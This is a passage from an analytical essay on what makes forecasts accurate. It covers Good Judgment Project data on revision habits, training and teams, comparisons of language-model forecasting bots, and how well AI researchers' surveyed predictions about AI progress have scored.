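The most accurate people revised often, in small steps, and rarely re-entered the same number. The statistical model predicts a Brier score of 0.36 for an untrained forecaster with average habits. The next table shows the predicted score for someone who is one standard deviation below or above average on one habit and average on the others.

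| Habit | Low | Predicted score | High | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (forecasts per question) | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Magnitude (points per revision) | 10 | 0.33 | 31 | 0.39 |
| Confirmation rate | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

Training lowered the predicted score from 0.36 to 0.34, a smaller difference than either the frequency or the magnitude of revisions made. The habits were also very stable. The correlation between a person's revision frequency on one half of the questions and on the other half was 0.98, compared with 0.75 for accuracy. An employer could therefore spot a promising forecaster from her revisions before many of her questions had resolved.

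Combining good habits made a larger difference. Atanasov and colleagues divided people at the median on frequency and magnitude. Those who made small, frequent revisions scored 0.292 and those who made large, infrequent ones scored 0.432. The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination.

Forecasters who made small, frequent revisions had a calibration error of 0.002 and a discrimination score of 0.293. Those who made large, infrequent revisions had 0.023 and 0.174. Uncertainty, which reflects how hard the questions are, was 0.583 for both groups. Most of the gap in accuracy therefore came from discrimination.

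### Neither stubborn nor jumpy

Small revisions can add up to a large change in a forecast, although they can look like stubbornness because each one moves it only a little. Suppose the evidence over two months justifies moving from 30% to 60%. A stubborn forecaster reads the news and enters 30% again. One who overreacts jumps to 80% after a dramatic headline and falls back to 40% when nothing follows. A third goes from 30% to 36%, then 45%, 52% and 60%, moving as far as the evidence justifies without ever reversing a revision.

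Stubbornly re-entering an old forecast and revising in small steps seem to be separate habits. People who often re-entered their old forecasts were no more likely than others to make small changes when they did revise. They were also less accurate, even though they logged in more often, so checking a question repeatedly does not ensure accuracy if the forecast never changes.

Atanasov and colleagues used a result from probability theory to test whether forecasters overreacted to evidence. If someone starts at probability p and responds correctly to evidence, the squares of all the later changes in her forecast should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known. For a starting forecast of 25%, the total is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. People who made small revisions exceeded the expected total by only 0.006 on average, which could be chance, while those who made large revisions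 exceeded it by 0.074, so they were changing their forecasts more than the evidence justified.

Forecasters would not necessarily do better by forcing themselves to make small revisions. The researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Shrinking the revisions made scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% made scores 0.3% better. By this test, most people's revisions were, if anything, slightly too small.

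Accurate forecasters could make small revisions because they started closer to the right answer, so the size of their revisions mainly reflected the accuracy of their first forecast. How often forecasters revised had no relation to the accuracy of their first forecast, but it was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last. Frequent revisers logged in more, clicked on more of the site's news links, and had more political knowledge. People who made small revisions did no more visible work than others, but they scored higher on tests of reasoning. Trained forecasters made revisions about 12% smaller than untrained ones, although they were not instructed to. Their training did cover starting from base rates, which may have improved their first forecasts.

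The link between small revisions and accuracy depends partly on the kind of question. 73% of the questions had a deadline and ended with the status quo intact, as with Assad. A forecaster could do well on these by starting near the status quo and moving closer to it as the deadline approached. On the remaining questions, the link was less than a third as strong and could have been chance, though only 165 people had answered enough of them to be included. The benefit of frequent revision stayed close to its usual strength on those questions.

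Superforecasters fit the general pattern of more frequent, smaller revisions. Once in their elite teams, they made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 in the main sample, and their average revision was 11 points instead of 20. Among superforecasters, smaller revisions were still associated with better scores, but the link with frequency was weaker and not statistically reliable. This may be because going from one forecast to three helps more than going from five to seven.

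In contrast to the earlier analysis, Atanasov and colleagues found no remaining link between political knowledge and accuracy once they allowed for revising habits, training, intelligence and open-mindedness. They studied only people working alone and included the size of revisions, and either difference might explain the disagreement. Both sets of results fit the idea that knowledgeable people did better largely because they kept their forecasts up to date. It is less certain whether knowledge helped them in any other way.

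### Current affairs are not a profession

The political tests consisted of true-or-false statements about current affairs, such as "Azerbaijan and Armenia have formally settled their border dispute." A diplomat who had spent ten years in the Caucasus would get the same credit for that question as someone who had seen a headline, so the tests did not measure professional expertise. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists "domain expertise" among the things that go with good forecasting, but a keen newspaper reader could pass the test behind that label.

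The comparison between knowledge and effort was also somewhat unfair to knowledge. A website can count forecasts exactly, whereas a short quiz measures knowledge with a good deal of error, and this error weakens correlations. The second-year quiz had a reliability of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the accuracy scores had 0.88. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two:

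−0.20 / √(0.64 × 0.88) ≈ −0.27.

That is still well short of the −0.49 for updating, but the gap is smaller than it first appears.

The volunteers were also an unusual group. They averaged 82% and 76% on the two political quizzes, and they did about as well as MIT students on a three-question reasoning test. If nearly everyone in a sample knows a lot, differences in knowledge will predict accuracy less well than they would among the general public. Because the results compare well-informed volunteers with one another, they can't show how an uninformed person who works hard would do against an expert who doesn't.

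All the questions were about politics, economics and other world affairs, and they resolved within months or a few years. AI Impacts accepts that the findings may not apply to technological progress or the more distant future, but notes that the recommended methods are not specific to politics. Atanasov and colleagues expect that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, as in clinical drug trials, which release data in a few very informative pieces. Forecasting AI benchmarks may be more like forecasting drug trials, because a score can jump on the day a company releases a new model.

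## Does effort cause accuracy, or do good forecasters simply work harder?

The volunteers who revised their forecasts most often and spent longest on each question tended to be the most accurate. This correlation doesn't show that effort made them accurate, because three explanations fit it, and each may be partly true.

The obvious explanation is that effort improves forecasts. Someone who checks the news every week will hear about a ceasefire before someone who doesn't, and can update her forecast.

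Able people may also enjoy forecasting more, and so do more of it. If this fully explained why forecasters who work longer are more accurate, persuading a less able forecaster to double her hours would not improve her accuracy.

The remaining explanation is timing. Forecasters have more news to go on a week before the deadline than three months before, so anyone who updates their forecast will tend to score better, even without special skill.

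Effort can also be a result of bad forecasting. In the tournament's final year, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, asked trained forecasters to tick which of ten principles they had used in explaining each forecast. Forecasts with "post-mortem analysis" ticked scored 1.04 on average, worse than the 0.42 average for all forecasts whose explanations used at least one principle. Chang and colleagues point out that people usually hold a post-mortem after a forecast has gone wrong, so the difference doesn't show that reviewing mistakes makes people less accurate.

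### How returning to a question improves the score

Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event doesn't happen. One forecaster gives the event a 40% chance on the first day and never updates her forecast. Her score is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 every day, so her average is 0.32.

A second forecaster also starts at 40%, but she moves to 20% after day 50 and to 5% after day 80. Her later forecasts score 0.08 and 0.005. Averaged over the 100 days, her score is

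0.5 × 0.32 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.185.

That is 42% lower than the first forecaster's score, although their first judgements were identical. (If the organisers averaged over her three forecasts instead of over days, she would score 0.135 and look better still.)

She could have made most of this gain without reading any news. Suppose the event is equally likely to happen on each remaining day. A 40% chance of it happening within 100 days means a 60% chance of it not happening. The chance of it not happening in the last 50 days is then the square root of 0.6, or about 77%, so on day 50 she should forecast 23%. With 20 days left, she should forecast 10%. A forecaster using only this rule and the date would score about 0.19.

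Some questions get easier over time because possible answers are ruled out. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compares this to baseball's World Series, which fewer teams can still win as the playoffs go on. The researchers studied a later tournament run by the same US agency and found that average accuracy rose steadily over the 12 weeks before questions resolved.

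The later forecasts are better, and anyone making a decision on day 90 would rather have the 5% than the 40%. But they are evidence that the second forecaster paid attention, not that she has better judgement. If both forecasters answered a new question on the same day, we would have no reason to expect her to do better.

Lowering a forecast as time runs out can also worsen a forecaster's score. One question, opened on 1 September 2011, was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, about the base rate for a four-month period, and gradually lowered their estimates. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved "yes". In their 2014 paper on training and teams, Mellers and colleagues report that trained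 teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The teams' forecasts may still have been sensible, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

### What happens when only first forecasts count

Analyzing only each person's first forecast removes the advantage of coming back later. Mellers and colleagues did this in their 2015 analysis of the 743 volunteers, after fitting their main statistical model, which combined the two kinds of effort with the tested traits, training and teamwork. In that model, the coefficients were −0.35 for updating (95% interval −0.42 to −0.29) and −0.17 for deliberation time (−0.24 to −0.10), with negative values again meaning greater accuracy.

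The effect of updating disappeared when the analysis included only first forecasts and was larger than in the main model when it included only last forecasts. The other associations, including the one with deliberation time, remained strong in both cases.

Among people of similar intelligence and knowledge, those who revised often were no better than others at judging a new question. This counts against the idea that frequent revision is mainly a sign of hidden talent, because a talented forecaster should have an advantage from the start. Atanasov and colleagues found the same pattern among people who worked alone.

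The reanalysis can't separate the benefit of reading the news from the benefit of waiting. A forecaster who returns on day 80 has usually done both. Researchers could compare her revised forecast with the first forecast of someone who discovers the question on day 80 and spends five minutes on it. If the newcomer did as well, having followed the question since the start would have little value.

The link between deliberation time and accuracy is harder to explain by timing, because it appears in people's first forecasts, before any revisions. But people who spend longer on a question may also be more interested in it or more conscientious in general. Careful people may also have waited longer before making their first forecasts, which would have given them more news to draw on.

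### What the experiments changed

Random assignment separates the effects of training and teamwork from those of talent and enthusiasm. If a computer randomly assigns forecasters to training or teams, able and keen people should be spread evenly across the groups, so a difference in accuracy must come from the treatment or from chance.

The Good Judgment Project ran randomized experiments on training and teamwork inside the tournament. In the first year, it randomly assigned volunteers to take a course in probability that lasted about 45 minutes, take a course on imagining scenarios, or get no training. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone while seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join a team that could share news and argue on a website. In the second year, it compared the probability course with no training, and teams with working alone. It also moved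 the 60 best forecasters from the first year into five elite teams.

The table shows average second-year scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month, grouped by when people made the forecast.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
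| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The top row gives a rough idea of how much timing matters. Untrained people working alone scored 0.46 in the first week and 0.26 in the last, a bigger difference than either training or teamwork made.

Joining a team helped more than training did. Among untrained people, it cut the average score from 0.46 to 0.38 in the first week and from 0.26 to 0.16 in the last. The gains from training were statistically reliable throughout the first year, but only in the middle weeks of the second. Training also seemed to add little for people in teams, except in the middle weeks.

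Mellers and colleagues checked whether the training and teamwork treatments improved accuracy only by getting people to forecast later or more often. Both treatments still predicted accuracy after the researchers adjusted for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question.

A place in a team is the closest these experiments came to assigning effort at random. Team members viewed questions for longer than people working alone and revised slightly more often, and because the assignment was random, the teams must have caused this extra work. The coefficients in the 2015 model give an estimate of how much the work mattered. Multiplying the effect of teams on each kind of effort by the effect of that effort on accuracy gives

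0.12 × 0.35 + 0.27 × 0.17 ≈ 0.09,

where the first term is for updating and the second for deliberation. The direct effect of teams was 0.19, so about a third of their total benefit went through the two kinds of effort. This estimate is only as good as the model, which assumes that no unmeasured quality, such as enthusiasm, affects both effort and accuracy. Researchers had assigned the teams at random, but people still chose how hard to work within them.

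Being on a team also did much more than increase effort. Members got extra instruction in giving and taking criticism, and they could read articles that others had found. Some of the benefit may not depend on discussion, because people who worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts did better than those who didn't, though not as well as the teams.

The superforecasters provide only limited evidence on whether effort causes accuracy. Their average score in the first week was slightly better than that of untrained individuals in the last week, so the passage of time alone doesn't explain their accuracy. They also made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. (The figure of 5.1 from Atanasov and colleagues excludes repeated entries.) Mellers and colleagues compare the elite teams to a "steroid injection". But the project had chosen these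 people for their accuracy, then gave them a flattering title and talented colleagues at the same time. Because no similar group of top performers stayed in ordinary teams, nobody can tell how much of their success came from the extra work.

### An hour of training and a year of practice

Chang and colleagues followed the training experiment through all four years of the tournament. The course changed from year to year but never took more than about an hour. It covered base rates, how to revise a forecast, averaging, statistical models and common errors, with some political science added in the last two years. The researchers compared only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a given year.

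| Year | Score, untrained | Score, trained | Improvement | Forecasts per question, untrained | Forecasts per question, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% | 1.35 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 1.47 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 1.90 | 4.27 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 2.53 | 3.11 |

(The first-year scores are for the probability course. The scenario course did about equally well, with an improvement of 11%.)

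An improvement of 6% to 12% is a good result for an hour of training, but it seems to have come from better methods rather than more effort. In the final year, trained forecasters reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and writing explanations, and untrained ones reported 4.1, a difference that could be chance. The two groups also made similar numbers of forecasts in total.

Trained people did revise their forecasts on each question more often. Chang and colleagues call the number of forecasts per question "targeted practice" and conclude that it promotes accuracy. But this is the same thing as belief updating, and nobody assigned it at random. The same problem arises with the two forecasters on the 100-day question, who differed only in whether they came back. Chang and colleagues also found that extra revising reliably explained part of the benefit of training in only two of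 the four years, and only a small part.

Chang and colleagues tested whether practice improves accuracy by comparing newcomers with veterans who had already taken part for a year, and found no significant benefit from experience. In the second year, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans both scored 0.39 (lower is better). In the third year, the untrained veterans did worse, scoring 0.36 against the newcomers' 0.33.

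The comparison was biased against the veterans, so it may understate the benefit of practice. The project had promoted the top 2% of each group to the elite teams, which removed the best veterans but not the best newcomers. Some of the newcomers, who were recruited in the third year, came from rival research teams in the same tournament and probably already had plenty of experience.

Chang and colleagues also report that trained and untrained forecasters both became more accurate over each year. They take this as a sign that practice improves accuracy. It may only mean that more of the open questions were close to resolving by the spring.

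None of these experiments randomly assigned people to spend more hours researching a question, to revise their forecasts every week instead of never, or to practise for two years instead of one. DellaVigna and Pope randomised the reward for accuracy and found that paying more made no difference, but their forecasters worked for only a few minutes. A forecasting site could easily test the effect of revising by sending each person reminders about a random half of their open questions, then comparing their accuracy on the two halves.

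### Doubts about practice

Some experienced forecasters expect practice to have steeply diminishing returns. In their view, a bright person soon learns to start from base rates and to avoid saying 99% too often, and then learns little from another hundred questions. If they are right, many people could become superforecasters with some effort, and existing superforecasters would owe their skill more to aptitude than to years of work. This is an intuition, and they don't claim to have measured it.

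The tournament data offer some evidence of diminishing returns. A course of under an hour had a clear effect, while Chang and colleagues detected no effect from a year of experience. The link between revising and accuracy was also weaker in the last two years (coefficients of −0.01) than in the first two (−0.08 and −0.07). People were revising more by then, so the weaker link might reflect diminishing returns, although a few people who revised constantly could have produced the same result.

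Persistence as a personality trait wasn't linked to greater accuracy either. The project measured "grit", a questionnaire score for sticking with long-term goals, in each of the first three years. Grittier forecasters were not more accurate in any of those years, and in the first they were slightly less accurate. This also counts against the idea that keen people are simply better forecasters, although a perseverance questionnaire may be a poor measure of how much someone enjoys forecasting.

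Stable differences between people might look like further evidence for aptitude. Himmelstein and colleagues studied 326 people who took about 50 minutes of tests and then forecast world events in 2018. Intelligence, thinking style, political knowledge, overconfidence, age, gender and education together explained about 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. The researchers also compared each person's accuracy on the earlier-resolving and later-resolving halves of the 188 questions. The correlation between the halves was 0.40 on one of their measures, which adjusted for question difficulty and for how late people had forecast, so good forecasters keep some of their advantage even after an adjustment for timing.

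Test results were most useful at the start, when no forecaster had a track record. As scores accumulated, past performance predicted future accuracy better than test results did.

That doesn't show that forecasting skill is innate, because a track record reflects habits as well as talent. A forecaster who reads foreign newspapers for an hour each morning will have a consistently good record for as long as she keeps doing it, and so will one with an unusual gift for probability. Himmelstein and colleagues' results don't distinguish between the two. If anything, the modest 14% leaves room for habits that the tests didn't measure.

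The doubts are also about practice, which is only one kind of effort. Even if more practice soon stops improving accuracy, forecasters still have to research each new question. Five years of forecasting oil prices, for example, doesn't tell a forecaster about the latest events in Damascus.

### Giving the same forecaster more research

Forecasting bots, programs in which a large language model searches for information and produces a probability, allow a cleaner comparison than people do. Researchers can run the same model on the same questions with more or less research, so differences in ability or enthusiasm can't explain a difference in accuracy. If both versions use material from the same date, newer information can't explain it either.

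Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, tested four models on 1,417 questions that had resolved by December 2025. They had stored about 10,000 web pages for each question in advance, so that the models could search without seeing the outcome. In one condition, each model did its own research, typically reading 5 to 20 pages in full over several rounds of searching. In the other, it got a summary that someone else's system had prepared and could not search any further. (These Brier scores are probably on the halved scale, so they are comparable only with one another.)

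| Model | Own research | Prepared summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus did much better with its own research than with the summary, but the other three models did about equally well with either. The value of research seems to depend on how well the forecaster does it. The summaries also came from a thorough search, so the comparison isn't quite between more research and less. On these questions, advice could matter as much as research. When Liptay and colleagues gave Gemini the same summaries with a more detailed prompt that included forecasting tips, its score improved from 0.141 to 0.129. Opus, doing its own research, scored 0.131 with or without the tips.

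In a review, the forecasting site Metaculus (2026) concludes that iterative search, in which a bot reads some results before deciding what to look for next, works better than a single round of searching. The evidence includes an experiment in which the developers of a bot called AIA Forecaster compared versions of it with different kinds of search. Removing search altogether made the bot's Brier score 3.6 times worse in a test on questions that were still open.

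Other results are less favourable to research. In a tournament in early 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the model DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups, including one with no research. The scores were mostly too close to tell apart. A few hundred questions may not be enough to detect a moderate benefit, or this older model may have made poor use of what it found.

Extra thinking had a more consistent effect in the same tournament. Metaculus entered eight pairs of bots. Both bots in a pair used the same model, but one ran at a standard setting and the other at a setting that allowed more reasoning. The bot with more reasoning won in all eight pairs. If the setting made no difference, the chance of this would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.004. The evidence is a little weaker than that figure implies, because every pair answered the same questions and one lucky question could have helped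 several bots at once. Still, this is about as close as anyone has come to randomly assigning how much a forecaster deliberates.

People may gain less than bots from looking things up, because a language model has to search for news from after its training data ends, which any newspaper reader already knows. More reasoning may also help a model in ways that an extra ten minutes wouldn't help a person. The bot results show that research and deliberation can improve a forecast when ability and timing are the same, but they don't measure how much a human forecaster would gain.

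Metaculus also surveyed the builders of 39 bots after its autumn 2025 tournament. The number of research sources a bot used correlated at 0.42 with its total score, and prize-winners used an average of 1.75 sources, compared with 1.00 for the rest. This doesn't show that extra sources raised scores, because a builder who connects several news services has probably taken care over other things too, and the winning bots also made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the others. The hours builders spent barely correlated with score (0.08), although everyone who reported at least 80 hours won some money.

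## How accurate have AI researchers been about AI?

AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers to forecast AI progress four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The respondents know the technology well but spend only minutes on the questionnaire, so their answers show roughly how well experts forecast with very little preparation. Some questions were about tasks that AI systems have since mastered, and several people have scored the answers to those questions.

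For each survey, the organisers emailed people who had recently published at leading conferences. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences for the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and offered them a reward for completing a questionnaire that took about 12 minutes. In 2022, AI Impacts recruited from the same two conferences. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts recruited from six venues and offered everyone $50, after a pilot study had compared paid and unpaid invitations.

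AI Impacts' report on the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, more than 18 months after the researchers answered. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved to 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date, machines do every task (HLMI) | 50% date, all occupations automatable |
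|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

(AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* put the 2022 date for HLMI at 2059. AI Impacts later gave it as 2060.)

AI Impacts gave respondents careful definitions but little other information. In its 2023 question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), it told them to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. It included no figures on past progress in the question. Half of those who answered gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person also made forecasts about four narrower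 tasks from a list of 39.

### How the 2016 forecasts scored

The 2016 survey included 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. AI Impacts told respondents to call a task feasible once "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the 32 had become feasible by early 2023. The researchers' median answers implied that about nine would be feasible by then.

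Levermore gave the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.38 on the scale where saying 50% every time scores 0.5 (0.19 on the halved scale). The score worsened to about 0.53 when he recalculated it as if the researchers had expected AI to take either 1.5 times as long or two-thirds as long to achieve every task. When he shuffled the dates randomly among the tasks, the score was 0.62, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

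However, 0.38 is less impressive than it looks beside 0.5. Someone who had somehow known that 10 of the 32 tasks would become feasible, but had no idea which, could have given each of them a 31% chance. That forecaster would have scored

2 × 0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.43.

The researchers beat this by a modest margin, without knowing the total in advance. Their forecasts may have been slightly better than their score, because Levermore rounded their probabilities down and estimates that his shortcuts made the score 5% to 10% worse.

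In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander graded the same answers in 2023 and was at first more impressed. By his count, the researchers had expected six tasks too early and six too late. They had given a 50% chance that AI would write a good high-school history essay by 2023, which was the right year. They were badly wrong only about the video game Angry Birds, where they had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans by then.

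These grades depend a good deal on the grader. Zhang and colleagues, in *Forecasting AI Progress*, count only two of the 2016 tasks as achieved by January 2022, including beating the best human players at Atari games. Alexander dates four tasks to before 2022 but lists the Atari one as still unmet in 2023. They also disagree about what the researchers had forecast for Atari. Alexander reports an even chance by 2026, while Zhang and colleagues, who combined the answers differently, report late 2033.

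The good score also covers only the first few years. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in 2051, and to prove publishable new theorems in 2066. Neither forecast lowered their score in 2023, but AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on Olympiad problems in July 2024, so the 2051 forecast already looks far too late.

### How the 2022 forecasts scored

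AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks again in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts were poor. Alexander found nine tasks that AI had achieved by the time he wrote. The table compares the dates he gave for these achievements with the median forecasts from the two surveys.

| Task | Achieved | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
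| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020.5 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than those in training | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer easily googled factoid questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | 2026.5 |
| Answer easily googled open-ended questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
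| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

On these nine tasks, the 2016 forecasts were off by an average of 2.2 years and the 2022 forecasts by 5.7 years, even though the latter were made six years later.

AI had already done the first three tasks before the 2022 survey began. AI Impacts kept them in so that the two surveys would match. Respondents who saw a finished task on the list may have assumed that the question meant something harder. But this doesn't explain their forecasts for the five tasks that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed. Respondents expected those to take between four and ten years. The survey counted a task as "feasible" if a leading lab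 could achieve it with a year of work, so the correct answer was zero years.

Alexander stresses that nine tasks came earlier than expected and none later. This sounds worse than it is. The earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, so no task could have been late when he graded them in 2023. The nine tasks also weren't independent tests, since anyone who failed to foresee one very capable chatbot got five of them wrong.

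The researchers' confidence is harder to excuse, because they had given less than a 10% chance that AI would succeed so soon at eight of the nine tasks. They were also bad at predicting the order in which AI would achieve the tasks. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual orders at only 0.1 to 0.2.

### Why one survey looked accurate and the next did not

Alexander suspects that many respondents think more about how far off a task is than about a particular date, so they call a moderately hard task "five to ten years away" almost regardless of when they are asked. If a researcher always says that a certain task is seven years off, and AI first manages it in 2023, her 2016 forecast will be exactly right and her 2022 forecast will be six years too late, though she reasoned the same way both times.

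If respondents thought only about how many years away an event was, every date should have moved six years later between the surveys. If they had fixed dates in mind and learned nothing new, the dates should not have moved. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two.

Many of the median forecasts in Alexander's tables are also a suspiciously round number of years ahead. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were for 2026, exactly ten years ahead. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years ahead and another six exactly ten. Medians of carefully calculated dates would be unlikely to cluster like this, but people often say "ten years" when they have only a general sense that something is hard.

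Thinking in distances doesn't explain every miss. The date researchers gave for AI writing simple Python code barely moved between the surveys, from 2026 in the 2016 survey to 2025 in the 2022 survey. The 2016 forecast was five years too late, which is an ordinary error for a forecast made a decade ahead. The 2022 forecast was wrong when researchers gave it, because AI could already write simple Python code. Anyone who had followed AI coding tools that year could have corrected it without forecasting anything, but a specialist in computer vision might not have followed them.

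Luck also contributed to the 2016 result. Habitually answering "five to ten years" is accurate when moderately hard tasks take that long, but not when a single new method solves many of them at once. A similar failure occurred before 2022. In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new group of researchers, who gave a 50% chance that the Atari milestone would be met by 2024. DeepMind published the system that met it, at least by Zhang and colleagues' reckoning, five or six months after the survey.

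Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey had also answered the 2016 survey, so the decline doesn't show that individuals got worse.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

The clearest sign that researchers answered without preparation is the gap between the last two columns of the first table. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers, chosen at random, when machines would be able to do every task (HLMI). It asked others when all occupations would be "fully automatable", meaning that someone could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2047 for the first question and 2116 for the second.

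These dates should lie close together, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task that a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, then someone could build machines to do the surgeon's job. So for any year t,

P(all occupations automatable by t) ≥ P(machines do every task by t).

A group that gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 should therefore give at least a 50% chance of full automation by then. AI Impacts' respondents instead gave full automation a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and received 1,714 answers to one and 774 to the other, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the people who answered each question. All four surveys have found a large gap.

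The 2016 answers contain an odder version of the same problem. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, but expected the job of AI researcher to take 109 years to automate. Those who took it in North America expected 74 and 124 years.

The best defence of the gap is that the two questions were worded differently. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself. Someone answering the question about occupations might think of priests, athletes or jurors and conclude that machines will never do every job. A minority of such answers could make the average date much later. AI Impacts could easily test this by adding the instruction to the occupations question in half of the questionnaires.

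A weaker defence is that respondents were thinking about when machines would be adopted. Grace and colleagues note that the occupations question emphasised the consequences for employment, so respondents may have pictured unions, regulators and cautious employers. That would explain their late dates, but it would mean they had answered a different question. The definition covers only whether machines could be built, however long employers might take to use them.

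The order of the questions may also matter. Alexander points out that respondents reached the question about all occupations after a list of particular jobs. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. If so, the later date may be the more considered one, which would weaken the case for quoting 2047 as the researchers' view.

None of this seems enough to justify a gap of 69 years. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents expect society to build machines that do everything better than people and then leave them unused for generations. According to Portfolio, the report on the latest round of the survey still calls the reason for the gap unclear and suggests that definitions and wording explain part of it.

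Misquoting the question can also hide the puzzle. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much less demanding definition that comes from an older survey. Under that definition, a long delay between automating most professions and automating all of them would be unsurprising.

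Levermore quotes another inconsistency from the 2016 survey, this time between answers about the same definition of HLMI. People asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 40 years, but people asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. If the two groups' answers had been consistent, the second median would have been 50%.

Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019. They write that asking for years instead of probabilities made timelines 57% shorter, but their coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale, so the reduction is about 43%. They also warn that none of their regression results would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

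Someone who had already worked out a forecast should give roughly the same answer to either form of the question. Alexander's explanation is that many respondents work on computer vision or robot arms and may never have asked themselves when machines will do everything. They form an opinion when they see the question, so small changes in wording have a large effect on their answers.

### Had the respondents thought about it before?

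If that explanation is right, the gaps should shrink among people who had already thought hard about AI timelines. The organisers asked respondents in both the 2016 and 2023 questionnaires how much they had thought about the subject, so this can be checked.

In the main published analysis of the 2016 timelines, Grace and colleagues tested whether the dates respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) varied with gender, citations, seniority, the form of the question, and where respondents had studied. Citations and seniority made no reliable difference, but respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 44 years sooner than those who had studied in North America. All of them had published at the same two conferences, so differences in technical knowledge are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

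Zhang and colleagues came a little closer to measuring forecasting experience by including familiarity with AI safety, a field whose members often discuss timelines. Researchers who were more familiar with the field gave slightly later dates, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Familiarity with AI safety is also a poor measure of whether someone has worked on a forecast.

The 2019 survey also reached 49 people who had answered the HLMI question in 2016. Their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but this change could again be due to chance, so their views had not clearly changed after three more years in the field. Nobody can yet say which date is more accurate.

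None of these analyses shows whether having thought about the subject makes a researcher's timeline more consistent, let alone more accurate. A useful start would be to compare answers to the two HLMI questions among the researchers who had thought about it most, although these researchers may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

### When researchers expected too much

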